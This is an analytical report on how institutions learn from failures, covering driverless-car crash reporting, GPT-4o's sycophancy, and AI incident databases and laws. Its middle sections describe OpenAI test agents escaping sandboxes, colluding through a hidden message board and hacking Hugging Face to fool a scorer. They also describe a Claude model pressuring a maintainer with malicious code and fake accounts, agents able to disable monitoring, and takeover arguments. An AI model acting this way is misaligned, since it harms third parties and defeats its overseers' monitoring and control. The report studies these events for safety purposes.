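According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency had few timely reports of such crashes before the order, and their quality varied by manufacturer. Its first public data release, in June 2022, covered about ten months and listed 392 crashes with driver assistance on, 273 of them in Teslas, and 130 crashes involving automated driving systems. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) reported that NHTSA had used the data to encourage several voluntary recalls.

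The counts don't show which cars are most dangerous, because a company whose cars automatically send back crash data will learn of more crashes than one that waits for customers to call. Ford, for example, learned of one fatal crash from a social media post two weeks later, and of another when investigators contacted it after a month, according to Consumer Reports' (2026) account of an NTSB investigation of the company.

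Companies also don't have to report how far their cars drive. Suppose one company has 200 crashes in 50 million miles and another has 20 in 2 million. The first has four crashes per million miles and the second has ten, but the public data would show only 200 and 20. For the same reason, a drop in reports could not show that companies had learned from earlier crashes.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her. According to Cruise, its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres), dragging her underneath.

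Cruise and General Motors hired a law firm to investigate what Cruise had told regulators. The firm found that Cruise had intended to play the full video in its meetings with regulators, but connection problems sometimes prevented this, Fortune (2024) reported. Cruise's staff never said aloud that the car had dragged the woman, and they also showed journalists an incomplete video. The law firm found no intent to deceive, and blamed poor leadership, poor coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

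California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, according to Self Drive News' *Cruise Incident Report Analysis*. Smart Cities Dive reported that by January 2024 the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating. Later that year Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business.

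The reporting order made that penalty possible, but it hadn't made Cruise describe the crash fully. Press coverage may not have supplied the missing details. The blogger Luu read five news stories about the law firm's 195-page report and suspected that four were written by people who hadn't read it. That is one reader's impression, but it suggests that heavy coverage doesn't guarantee that people learn what went wrong.

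### What the 2025 changes leave out

A year later, one of the president-elect's transition teams recommended ending the reporting order, according to a Reuters story cited by Consumer Reports (2025). NHTSA kept the order, but from June 2025 it replaced the one-day reporting deadline with a five-day one, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) also introduced a $1,000 damage threshold for reporting minor crashes of automated cars. If a van backs into a stopped robotaxi and does $800 of damage, the company doesn't have to report it unless someone needs hospital treatment or the crash meets another test of severity. The company must still report a crash with the same damage if the robotaxi rolls into the van.

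NHTSA reasons that minor bumps seldom help its investigations. But it acknowledges in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that an automated car can contribute to a crash while standing still. For example, a robotaxi might stop in a traffic lane for no good reason, and the small collisions it causes could now go unreported.

The order never covered near-misses, because it defines a crash as a physical impact. NHTSA declined to add them in May 2026 because that would increase the burden on companies. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* (2026) puts the expected number of reports at about 9,574 a year. NASA's aviation reporting system received nearly that many in an average month of 2023, most of them about events without a crash.

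The public sees less information about crashes than NHTSA does. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and parts of their written account of the crash. Consumer Reports objects that outsiders often need the written account to understand how a crash happened.

The order will expire in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews or replaces it. The agency plans to turn it into a regulation, and Mondaq reports that the proposal may require companies to report fleet sizes and miles driven. Researchers could use those figures to calculate crash rates and see whether a fix had lasted.

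### Driverless cars in late 2026

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals for a human operator. NHTSA opened an audit of their safety certification the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Removing the operator doesn't prove that anyone forgot Tempe, because the operator there failed to prevent the crash and driving software has improved greatly since 2018.

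The federal government has proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars (Law360, *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). But it is also developing requirements for how such cars behave on the road, in response to mishaps (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). A week before that report, NHTSA's head told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars getting in the way of emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026).

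| Period | Signs of attention | Company practice | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018–2020 | Arizona's governor acted within eight days | Uber stopped tests for nine months, then resumed with more safeguards | NHTSA declined to require self-assessments |
| Reporting order, 2021 | No clear sign of a new peak | Companies began sending crash reports | First version of the order |
| Cruise, 2023–2024 | National news coverage and several official investigations | Cruise lost its permits, then its funding | California and NHTSA used powers they already had |
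| Order amended, 2025 | Consumer groups defended the order | Companies had more time and fewer minor crashes to report | Longer deadline and a damage threshold |
| Late 2026 | Regulators focused on school buses and emergency vehicles | Taxis without manual controls entered service | Order still in force, with new rules in preparation |

The attention column is the weakest because it lists events rather than measurements. One survey suggests that people still care about the subject. In January 2026, 89% of 2,228 American adults told Consumer Reports that companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents involving their self-driving cars. But a single survey can't show whether concern has risen or fallen since 2018.

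### Why ChatGPT began to flatter its users

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

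By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough flattery from GPT-4o to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the developer Willison called the problem "a big story"; he had already heard from several journalists.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early view of the causes. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several measures and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring answers. The update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main measure, which had limited flattery.

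A simple version of the scoring shows how this can happen:

R = (1 − w)·P + w·U

R is an answer's total score, P its score on the main measure, U its score from user ratings and w the weight given to those ratings. Say an honest answer scores 0.8 on P and 0.5 on U, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. With w at 0.3, the honest answer wins by 0.71 to 0.62. With w at 0.5, the flattering one wins by 0.70 to 0.65. The switch comes at about 0.43, so a model's behaviour can change noticeably after a modest change in weight. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its own.)

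OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published guidelines for the model discouraged it, but its pre-release checks did not include a test for it. Some expert testers felt the new model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the other tests looked good and users in a small trial liked it. Like the controllers near Reagan National, the testers noticed a problem but did not have the final say.

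### Which promises OpenAI kept

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, and give more weight to testers' judgement. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, and said it might let volunteers try some models early.

OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy has the clearest follow-up. The system card for GPT-5, the safety document that OpenAI published with that model in August 2025, included a sycophancy test. GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. OpenAI ran these tests itself and had also used a sycophancy score to train GPT-5, so the model may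 have learned partly to satisfy the scoring.

At least once, OpenAI also kept its promise to announce small updates. When it made GPT-5 warmer later that month, it told users and reported that its tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

OpenAI's promise to block launches is harder to check, because a system card describes a model that OpenAI released. It can't show how much testers' doubts influenced OpenAI's decisions or whether those doubts ever stopped a launch.

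When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, many users protested, and within days OpenAI gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again. The restored model was nearly three times as sycophantic as GPT-5 by OpenAI's own test, though it was not the version withdrawn in April. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Bringing it back looks more like a response to the kind of pressure that led to the April update, when users' approval outweighed other evidence, than like forgetting, since OpenAI had just measured the difference between the two models.

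### Do AI firms repeat known failures?

The driverless-car and GPT-4o cases give the dates and order of events, but they don't show how fast institutions forget. To estimate that rate, researchers would need the same measurement at several times, such as OpenAI's sycophancy score for every release or the share of test cars with two operators. Two cases also can't show how often AI firms repeat known failures, though they could show that firms don't always do so.

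Uber's test programme is the best counterexample. After the crash, it began building a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks, which it expected to take four to five years. Aurora, another self-driving company, later took over Uber's unit. In an interview published by Aurora (2021), the NTSB's chairman said the board had rated the unit's response as exceeding what it recommended. Responses to only five other highway recommendations had earned that rating since 2010.

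The head of the safety board gave the praise, but it appeared on the website of a company that benefited from it. The date is also uncertain, because the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* dates the closure of that recommendation to April 2024. More importantly, the rating covers what the unit did in the first years after the crash, so it can't show whether Aurora kept the system going under new managers.

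GPT-5's lower sycophancy score is a second counterexample, though it covers a much shorter period. There may be many others, since a fix that works produces no news. Any list of AI failures taken from press reports will therefore make firms look more forgetful than they are.

A known failure may have continued at Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities. The company changed its software after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. Reports of the same behaviour kept coming, and federal regulators are now investigating whether the fix worked in nearly 2,900 cars, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). If the fix never worked, Waymo hadn't yet solved the problem, so this wouldn't be a case of forgetting.

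The reporting order covered crashes, so it would not reliably have revealed cars passing school buses without hitting anyone. A required review of developers' safety self-assessments might have raised the issue sooner. In April 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA to consider school buses when it examined those assessments. NHTSA never made the assessments compulsory, and that recommendation was also still open in June 2026.

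## The AI agent break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026

The eight-year record of driverless-car failures contains few repeated measurements. The record of the break-in at Hugging Face covers less than five months, but more of it is public. OpenAI published a dated account of what its agents did, outside researchers read the agents' messages, and pollsters had asked Americans about AI a few weeks earlier.

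### Two months of warnings

OpenAI was running a set of tests called ExploitGym, in which an AI agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI used fewer safeguards in these tests than in its products because it wanted to know what the models could do.

The first sign of trouble came on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a shared store of software packages, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By late May agents had also reached the internet without permission, and a team at OpenAI had noticed both kinds of behaviour. On 4 July agents used the store so heavily that it stopped working. Security staff rebuilt it, unintentionally wiping the agents' messages, and the tests resumed. The leaders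 of that response didn't know that agents had been using the store as a message board. By 8 July agents had set up a new one.

For about six weeks, one team knew something that the people handling the July outage did not. The lesson was lost because it never reached them, not because anyone forgot it. In the same way, the warning from Davis-Besse never reached Three Mile Island.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July but didn't yet know who had carried it out, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control, hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI realised it was involved only on 20 July, after an alarm about its own network, and disclosed its part the next day.

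OpenAI calculates that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved that system using findings from the investigation, so the estimate benefits from hindsight. Before July, OpenAI was already monitoring many training runs, but not these tests.

### What outside investigators found

OpenAI invited in METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

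The agents divided up the work. One of them sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Some agents refused to take part, and a few described the attack as unethical. Most of the activity came from a single unreleased research model. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%.

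Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had found a general way to work out the flags without solving the tasks. They carried on because published material about the test suggested that the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

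News reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, at first described the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. A lab that remembers it that way may guard its solutions better, which would have done little here because the agents already had them.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, and they relied on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", for much of the reading. OpenAI set the period they could study and could redact anything that was not already public. They report that, apart from the redactions they disclose, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were outside the scope of their work.

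On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued against calling a report independent when the company controlled access and redactions. The reader wanted neutral investigators to have the kind of access the NTSB has. After the collision near Reagan National, the NTSB could examine how the FAA had handled years of warnings, but nobody from outside did the equivalent at OpenAI in August.

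### An incident for some, a near-miss for others

The break-in was an incident for OpenAI as well as Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents broke several safety limits and gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. At Hugging Face, the agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some source code, according to Dubach (2026) in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

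The break-in was closer to a near-miss for the many developers who download software and models from Hugging Face. Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that had reached users, though Dubach points out that the agents may still have had the access to make one. OpenAI also reports no effect on its customers' data.

Luck seems to have limited the harm more than any safeguard at OpenAI did. The agents were after test scores and had no reason to sabotage anything. Many of their runs ended early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. OpenAI's alarm came a week later. Hugging Face defended itself, but the safety limits on the American AI model it first tried hindered the work, and it switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

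OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". In near-miss experiments, this kind of description, of a disaster that almost happened, tends to make people more careful. The company's assurance that customers were unaffected is also accurate, but it encourages the more comforting interpretation.

### A Claude model attacks a real project

In the same month, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute reported in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that the model had submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. It reported that no harm resulted, which makes this a near-miss for the maintainer.

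Constellation Research's *OpenAI* reports 19 attempted attacks. Most of the activity came from Mythos 5, and two actions involved GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic published its own assessment in October and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. As with bank stress tests, the improvement may be partly an effect of being tested.

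### Which responses the break-in caused

| Date (2026) | Response | Link to the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | Direct |
| Early August | OpenAI delays its Astra model | Mostly separate, since Astra took no part |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks | Mixed |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its findings and new monitoring rules | Direct |
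| Late September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Unclear |
| 30 September | California serves OpenAI with a subpoena | Direct |
| October | OpenAI reports that its internal agents could disable monitoring | A later discovery |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Direct, with later discoveries added |

OpenAI's new rules for handling alarms have the clearest link to the break-in. They cover who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also made monitoring of written reasoning compulsory whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. In October, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, it reported that it monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models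 at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts.)

The training pause is harder to attribute to the break-in. It was the first time OpenAI had paused part of its development over safety, but the company had also concluded that Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Its Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023, already committed it to pausing at that level. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Eight days later, OpenAI gave the break-in and Astra as two separate reasons for the safeguards in its own account. OpenAI would probably have paused in some form anyway, but the break-in may have made the pause longer or broader.

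A later decision suggests that the caution lasted beyond August. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after it fell short in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o episode to block launches over bad behaviour, and this is a public example of it keeping that promise. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

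### California's lawsuit

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general began investigating OpenAI after the attack, which the state now calls "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the lawsuit singles out one company over a problem that every major lab has identified.

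The state is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, a trivial amount for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, but orders to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more. If those orders made OpenAI report to the court at set times, they could also act as a required review.

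California's lawsuit against OpenAI brought the July attack back into the news four months later and tied it to newer findings. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, notes that the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure about agents that could disable monitoring. The complaint also cites research OpenAI published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

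### Public opinion hardly moved

If the break-in had frightened the public, more Americans should have told pollsters afterwards that AI was moving too fast. YouGov asked about this in the weeks before the attack (YouGov, 2026) and again a few days after OpenAI's disclosure (YouGov, 2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives an earlier figure. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a later one, from a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation.

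| Poll | When (2026) | Think AI is moving too fast |
|---|---|---|
| Pew | 17–23 February | 63% |
| YouGov (similar wording) | 9–11 May | 71% |
| YouGov | 29 May – 1 June | 65% |
| YouGov | 25–27 July | 63% |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | 64% |

The July figure is two points lower than the figure from just before the attack. YouGov gives its July poll a margin of error of about 3.3 points. If the earlier poll had the same margin, the margin on the difference between them is 3.3 × √2, or about 4.7 points, so a small rise or fall would not show up. The share had also dropped by six points during May, before the attack, though YouGov worded the question slightly differently.

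The answers to this question show no rise in concern, so there is no decline from which to calculate a half-life. It may also have been the wrong question, because someone who already thought AI was moving too fast could become much more worried without changing their answer.

Results on other questions were mixed. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Yet the title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggests that concern had risen sharply by mid-September. That rise could be a delayed reaction to the attack, or a reaction to the news in August and September about pauses and rogue agents.

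Americans also seem less worried about incidents like the one at Hugging Face than about deliberate misuse. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

Daily page views or searches would show more about attention than these polls do, but the two-phase curve fitted to air crashes would be a poor guide to how that attention faded. With typical values for aviation accidents, the fast initial decline would have been almost over by 31 July. OpenAI then presented new details at a security conference on 5 August and made further announcements on 18 and 26 August. A curve fitted to a single peak would mix fading attention to the first story with new attention to the later ones. It would also need close to a year of data, and only 137 days had passed since OpenAI's disclosure by 5 December.

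### Do warning shots lead to action?

Cotra, one of the outside investigators, thinks the attack is a major warning shot and may be the last clear one. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra argues that the attack was more than halfway to an AI takeover that would begin inside an AI company. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Cotra expects that within about six months, leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation going inside a lab, and adds that companies could also play down what they find. If Cotra is right, a lack of news about AI break-ins in 2027 would not be reassuring.

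One reader replied that "rogue agency" may not be the best description, since the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete a task. Another asked why OpenAI hadn't run the tests on machines with no outside connections. Both replies make the attack look more like a fixable mistake in testing and less like a warning about AI in general. OpenAI's account partly supports this view. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. But the models had also behaved badly in training, so the conditions of a single test don't fully explain their behavior.

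Even people who believe the warning may not act on it. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters that finished about five weeks before the attack, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). More alarm might not put much more pressure on politicians unless voters also came to care more about AI relative to other issues.

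Many people support AI regulation when pollsters ask about it directly. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. President Trump has opposed a slowdown, citing competition with China.

### Lasting change or a brief pause

The evidence that the break-in changed practice for good is what OpenAI has written into its rules and what it has given up. A rule about who can stop a run may still work after the engineers who remember July have left. On 26 August OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company reported significant costs and delays to its research. A source also told Axios that the attack had started a broader shift in how AI labs think about building larger models safely. But most of this evidence is OpenAI's description of its own conduct, and all of it comes from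 the first few months. Organisations are usually most careful soon after an incident, as NASA was in the first years after Challenger.

Those who expect the change to wear off point to competition. OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some releases, but neither is stopping, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. That may be true of its products, and the British institute had turned off the cyber safeguards for its test. But a lab that treats a competitor's accident as the competitor's problem will learn less from it. US airlines improved after other airlines' accidents, but an airline gains little by being first to fly a new kind of plane with an unknown fault.

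In February 2026, five months before the break-in, Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them (Axios, *Exclusive*, 2026). Its reasoning concerned what would happen if one developer paused alone. The withdrawal shows that an AI lab can drop a written commitment without an accident or a change in the law, but it came too early to be a sign that labs have forgotten the break-in.

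The evidence that OpenAI changed its practice is so far stronger than the evidence that competition has undone the change. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November doesn't show whether the change has been undone, because OpenAI may have fixed what was wrong with the previous model.

### What to measure in 2027 and 2028

Better evidence would come from measuring the same things in July 2027 and July 2028, 12 and 24 months after the attack.

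| Measure | If the change lasts | If it erodes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training runs and tests under monitoring | Stays near the level OpenAI now requires | Exemptions grow, or the rule covers fewer models |
| Serious alerts that lead to a pause within 30 minutes | Steady, with outside checks | Falls as staff get used to false alarms |
| Loss-of-control incidents that OpenAI discloses | Well above the third that California alleges | Stays at a third or falls |
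| Launches delayed for safety | Some delays, even when a competitor is ahead | None, or waivers near launch dates |

The first check, at 12 months, would show whether the new rules were still in force after a budget round and a few releases by competitors. By 24 months, many of the people who handled the attack may have left, so a rule that still works then would be a better sign of institutional memory than one followed only by the people who wrote it.

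At least two dates are also needed to tell slow forgetting from a partial but lasting change. Suppose OpenAI added 100 staff to respond to alerts after the attack, and 70 of the extra staff remained after a year. After two years, about 49 would remain if the response were decaying exponentially, but about 70 if OpenAI had cut back once and then kept a permanent team. Another serious break-in before July 2028 would make the comparison unreliable, because any extra staff at that point might be a response to the newer attack.

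## AI incident databases and reporting laws

A written record could keep the Hugging Face break-in from being forgotten after the people who handled it are gone, but only if someone has a reason to read it. Two public databases collect AI incidents, and California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to report some of them.

### How the databases find events

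The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers, who send in news articles and a smaller number of academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. Human editors decide which describe an incident. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions in the database. Of those submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, an average of about 40 each. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read.

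The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is automated. A news platform supplies groups of articles about the same event, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. In the same count, it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The software works through articles four days at a time, so it may record a follow-up story from the next week as a new event.

Both databases rely on news because companies and governments share few incident records of their own. This reliance makes the counts hard to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only three separate cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general trends.

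They also used figures that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT to estimate that Americans had about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The estimate is rough because it assumes that other chatbots respond much as ChatGPT does, but even if it were a hundred times too high, there would still be tens of thousands of conversations, compared with three cases. Over the same period, the number of conversations in which people sought this kind of support rose faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to 33%.

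### Six places to lose an event

An event has to pass six filters to enter a public database, according to Mengesha and colleagues:

1. Detection: someone can tell that harm occurred.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as an AI failure.
3. Recording: someone makes a record, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
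6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

An event must pass all six filters to reach the database, so the losses multiply. If 80% of the events reaching each filter passed it, 26% would enter the database (0.8⁶). If half passed each one, fewer than 2% would. A shocking answer from an American chatbot can go viral and pass all six within days. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never enter the database, because no single victim can afford to pursue the case and no journalist covers it.

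Near-misses inside AI labs tend to go undisclosed. For example, the early signs that OpenAI's agents were escaping became public only after the attack on Hugging Face.

News reports can also leave out an incident's cause. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that public databases usually lack an agent's written reasoning and browsing history, which developers consider sensitive. They recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request. The first news stories about the Hugging Face attack got the agents' motive wrong, and a database entry based only on those stories would have preserved the error.

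### Eight years of the AI Incident Database

The database's founder, McGregor, began work on it in 2018 because companies were repeating each other's mistakes and had no shared record of them. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, calls it "the world's standard measure of AI harms", though this is the founder's own judgement. More concretely, the Guardian used the database's analysis to report on the scale of deepfake fraud, and the OECD built its reporting framework partly on the project's work.

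McGregor had hoped companies and governments would contribute their own records, but they mostly haven't. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that most of the top contributors come from civil society.

There seems to be no public evidence that AI developers routinely consult the database before a release. McGregor writes that the project has helped thousands of researchers, educators and engineers build better and safer systems, but gives no example of a developer changing or delaying a launch because of an entry. Developers may check the database privately. The California and New York laws require them to publish risk assessments when they release a major model, but not to search past incidents first.

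### What the laws require

The three state laws apply to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The laws share a definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
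- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single event.

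The table draws on AGORA's archived copy of the California law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and on the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois information comes from a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and the European information from Mengesha and colleagues and Sidhu and colleagues. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the postponed European dates.

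| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | High-risk duties postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| Who reports | Frontier developers; the public may | Frontier developers; the public may | Frontier developers; the public may | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems; providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
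| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights duties |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | High-risk systems: 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
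| Near-misses | Only deception of the developer | Only deception of the developer | Only deception of the developer | No |
| Who analyses reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency | National authorities or the EU AI Office, case by case |
| What comes out | Yearly anonymised summary for lawmakers from 2027 | Yearly anonymised summary for lawmakers from 2028 | Yearly anonymised public summary from 2029; redacted audit reports | No duty to publish reports |
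| Recurring review | Large developers review their safety framework yearly | Large developers review their safety framework yearly | The same, plus a yearly independent audit | Continuous monitoring by providers, with no set method |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models adds detail to the AI Act. It asks developers of the riskiest models to collect and analyse data after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify how. Ezell and colleagues found a similar gap in the code's third draft, which called for a "root cause analysis" of serious incidents without explaining how to do one.

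Most near-misses fall outside all four laws. Claude Mythos 5 used its fake accounts against a software maintainer, but the state laws cover deception only when the target is the model's own developer. Whether they cover the Hugging Face break-in is harder to determine. Nobody was hurt, so only the deception clause could apply, and OpenAI could argue that it set up the test to bring out hacking. A regulator could reply that the test was not designed to make agents deceive OpenAI, but the regulator would still have to show that fooling an automated scorer counts as evading a developer's monitoring.

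California says OpenAI acknowledged 80 or more loss-of-control incidents. Here too, SB 53 did not require a report unless an incident injured someone or met the deception clause.

### Must anyone read the report again, and must anyone act?

A report preserves institutional memory only if people return to it and act on it. Neither public database ensures that they do. A volunteer editor or a language model reads each submission once, and after that nobody has to read it or act on it.

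California's Office of Emergency Services must review every incident report from a developer, though it may ignore those from the public. From 2027, staff must return to the reports to write a yearly summary, but each summary covers only the incidents reviewed since the last one, so the office never has to look at older incidents again. The office may pass reports to other officials, but it doesn't have to act on them. The state's Department of Technology must consider each year whether definitions such as "frontier model" need updating, but it doesn't have to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

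New York's law goes slightly further. The new office must include any changes it recommends to the law in its yearly summary, and it can write rules that require more information after an incident. Large developers will pay for the office, which should protect it somewhat from the budget cuts that have weakened workplace inspections. These developers must also follow their own safety frameworks, which have to describe how they respond to critical incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

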